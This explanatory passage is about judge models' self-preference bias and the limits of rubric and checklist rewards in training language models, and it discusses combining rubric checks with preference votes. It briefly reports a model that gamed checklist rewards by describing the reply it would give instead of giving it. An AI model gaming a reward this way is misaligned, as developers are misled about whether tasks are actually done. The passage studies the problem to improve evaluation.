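If a judge scores a model 10 points above the reference but scores every model 4 points too high on average, the inflation is 6 points. Gemma 3 4B, a small and inaccurate judge, inflated its own score the most, by 10.9 points. Judges from other families also overrated it, by about 1 point on average. GPT-5 inflated its own score by 4.6 points, which could easily change the order of leading models. Llama 4 Maverick's score for itself was almost exactly right. Because the reference vote included a judge from every family, it probably hides some of the bias.

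On IFEval, judges still showed much less self-preference when they checked rubric items than when they compared two replies. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five judges reduced the bias, lowering the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.2 to 4.2. Voting couldn't remove the bias completely, partly because judges from different families tend to make the same mistakes.

### Which items show more self-preference

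To find out which kinds of item make the bias worse, Pombal and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 211,872 HealthBench verdicts. Each verdict concerned an item where the judge could give undeserved credit, by passing a requirement the reply had failed or by missing a fault it had. In simplified form:

log-odds of undeserved credit = judge's leniency + difficulty of the conversation + effect of the item's type + (if the reply is the judge's own) a general effect + an extra effect for that type

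The full version also has a term for replies from the judge's model family. The first terms account for judges that are lenient toward all replies and items that are hard for every judge. The last term shows whether a type of item increases self-preference in particular. The table gives it as an odds ratio, where 1 means no extra self-preference.

| Type of item | Compared with | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
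|---|---|---|---|
| Communication theme | Items without a theme | 6.5 | 1.1–38 |
| Emergency referral theme | Items without a theme | 2.2 | 1.2–3.9 |
| Global health theme | Items without a theme | 2.1 | 1.1–4.1 |
| Describes a fault | Describes a merit | 1.08 | 1.01–1.16 |
| Checks communication quality | Checks accuracy | 0.97 | 0.83–1.13 |
| Checks instruction following | Checks accuracy | 0.95 | 0.80–1.12 |

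Suppose a judge gives undeserved credit on 10% of the emergency items that other models fail, and shows no self-preference on items without a theme. With an odds ratio of 2.2, it would give undeserved credit on about 20% of the emergency items that its own replies fail.

Pombal and colleagues describe the bias on instruction-following items as comparatively low, but the interval includes 1, so the regression doesn't show that these items differ from accuracy items. It also doesn't show that subjective items are the most biased. The communication theme has the highest ratio, but the items that directly grade communication quality show no extra bias. Wording an item as a fault, such as "gives the wrong return limit", has a detectable but very small effect.

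### What a list leaves out

Any requirement the rubric omits still goes unchecked. The reply "30 days. Order number?" passes all three of the shop's tests, though nobody at the shop would want to send it. The rubric has no item for courtesy, so training a model on this rubric alone would not reward politeness.

Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists have a larger gap of this kind. On the safety part of RewardBench, the preferred reply got the higher checklist score 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for scores from the Skywork reward model. The checklists came from users' instructions, and people who ask for something dangerous don't usually add that the model should refuse. The researchers say their method isn't a substitute for safety training.

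A model can also satisfy the wording of a checklist item without serving its purpose. In Viswanathan and colleagues' early experiments, the trained model sometimes described the reply it would give instead of giving it, and such a description can mention everything on a checklist. To address this, they added an item to every checklist requiring a direct answer in a suitable tone, without irrelevant material. This item probably works because it is so broad, but its breadth also makes it close to an overall verdict, so the judge's preferences about length and tone can influence it again.

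Bad replies can pass a program's checks even more easily. In one example from the same study, the request was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and one reply was a jumble of words from several languages. The program gave it full marks, while the judge with the checklist gave it zero.

Some qualities are hard to put on a list. An introduction can state the problem, cite earlier work and list its contributions, yet still be tedious to read. Meta AI's researchers compared sections of published computer science papers with model-written versions, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). Language-model judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With a standard grading rubric, a judge scored the model's version higher every time, so the rubric made the problem worse.

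Meta then built rubrics that favoured the experts' writing and reported large gains for a model trained on them. However, the human evidence consists of only 38 judgements, and in 18 of them the researchers were rating sections of their own papers.

Requirements that depend on what happens after the reply need a different test. To check Reply B's promise to start the return, the shop would have to run the assistant in a test system and see whether a return appears. In November 2026, Arena described a similar approach for software, in which an agent tests an application by using it. Training a model with this test as the only reward raised its Arena score by 50 points.

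### Combining votes with checks

Votes are still useful for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as whether a reply sounds kind or a story is funny. Raters' choices can also reveal something that no one thought to put on the list. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a preference reward to balance their programs. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, still lists preference training as one of three main methods, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

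Image generation needs both rubric and preference rewards, because a program or judge can check whether a picture shows three cats, but its beauty is a matter of taste. *RubricRL* (2025) bases its reward on a separate checklist for each prompt, with items such as whether the right objects appear. In October 2026, Arena introduced a method combining rubric rewards with a preference reward based on five million votes. The method moved the open model FLUX.2-dev to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard and put Ideogram 4 ahead of every open-source model listed there.

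The results are impressive, but the leaderboard ranks models by the same kind of vote used in training. To learn whether the rubric made the pictures more faithful to the prompt, Arena would need to compare models trained with and without the rubric on a separate test of the requirements.

Developers can also use votes to help write the rubric. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) learns a small set of written rules from people's choices between images. Such rules can inherit the voters' biases. If voters favour bright colours regardless of the prompt, "uses bright colours" may become a rule. A developer can read that rule and delete it, which is an advantage over an ordinary reward model.

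When a developer adds the two rewards, their weights determine whether the checks have any effect. In the boots example, Reply A's sympathy and layout were worth 1.2 units of reward to raters who checked nothing. If each requirement is worth 0.4 units, Reply B's three passes also add up to 1.2, and the replies tie. The table shows the effect of training with β = 0.5 on a model that initially writes half its replies like A.

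| Reward for each requirement met | Replies like A after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 1.0 | 3% |

A stricter option is to discard any reply that fails a requirement and use votes only to choose among the rest. The shop's customers could then choose between a warm 70-word reply and a plain 19-word one, both of which state the correct return limit. This method works well for picking a reply from several samples. In training, it fails when the model can't yet meet all the requirements, because every reply is discarded and the model has nothing to learn from. A developer could start by giving credit for each requirement met and introduce the stricter rule once some replies meet them all.
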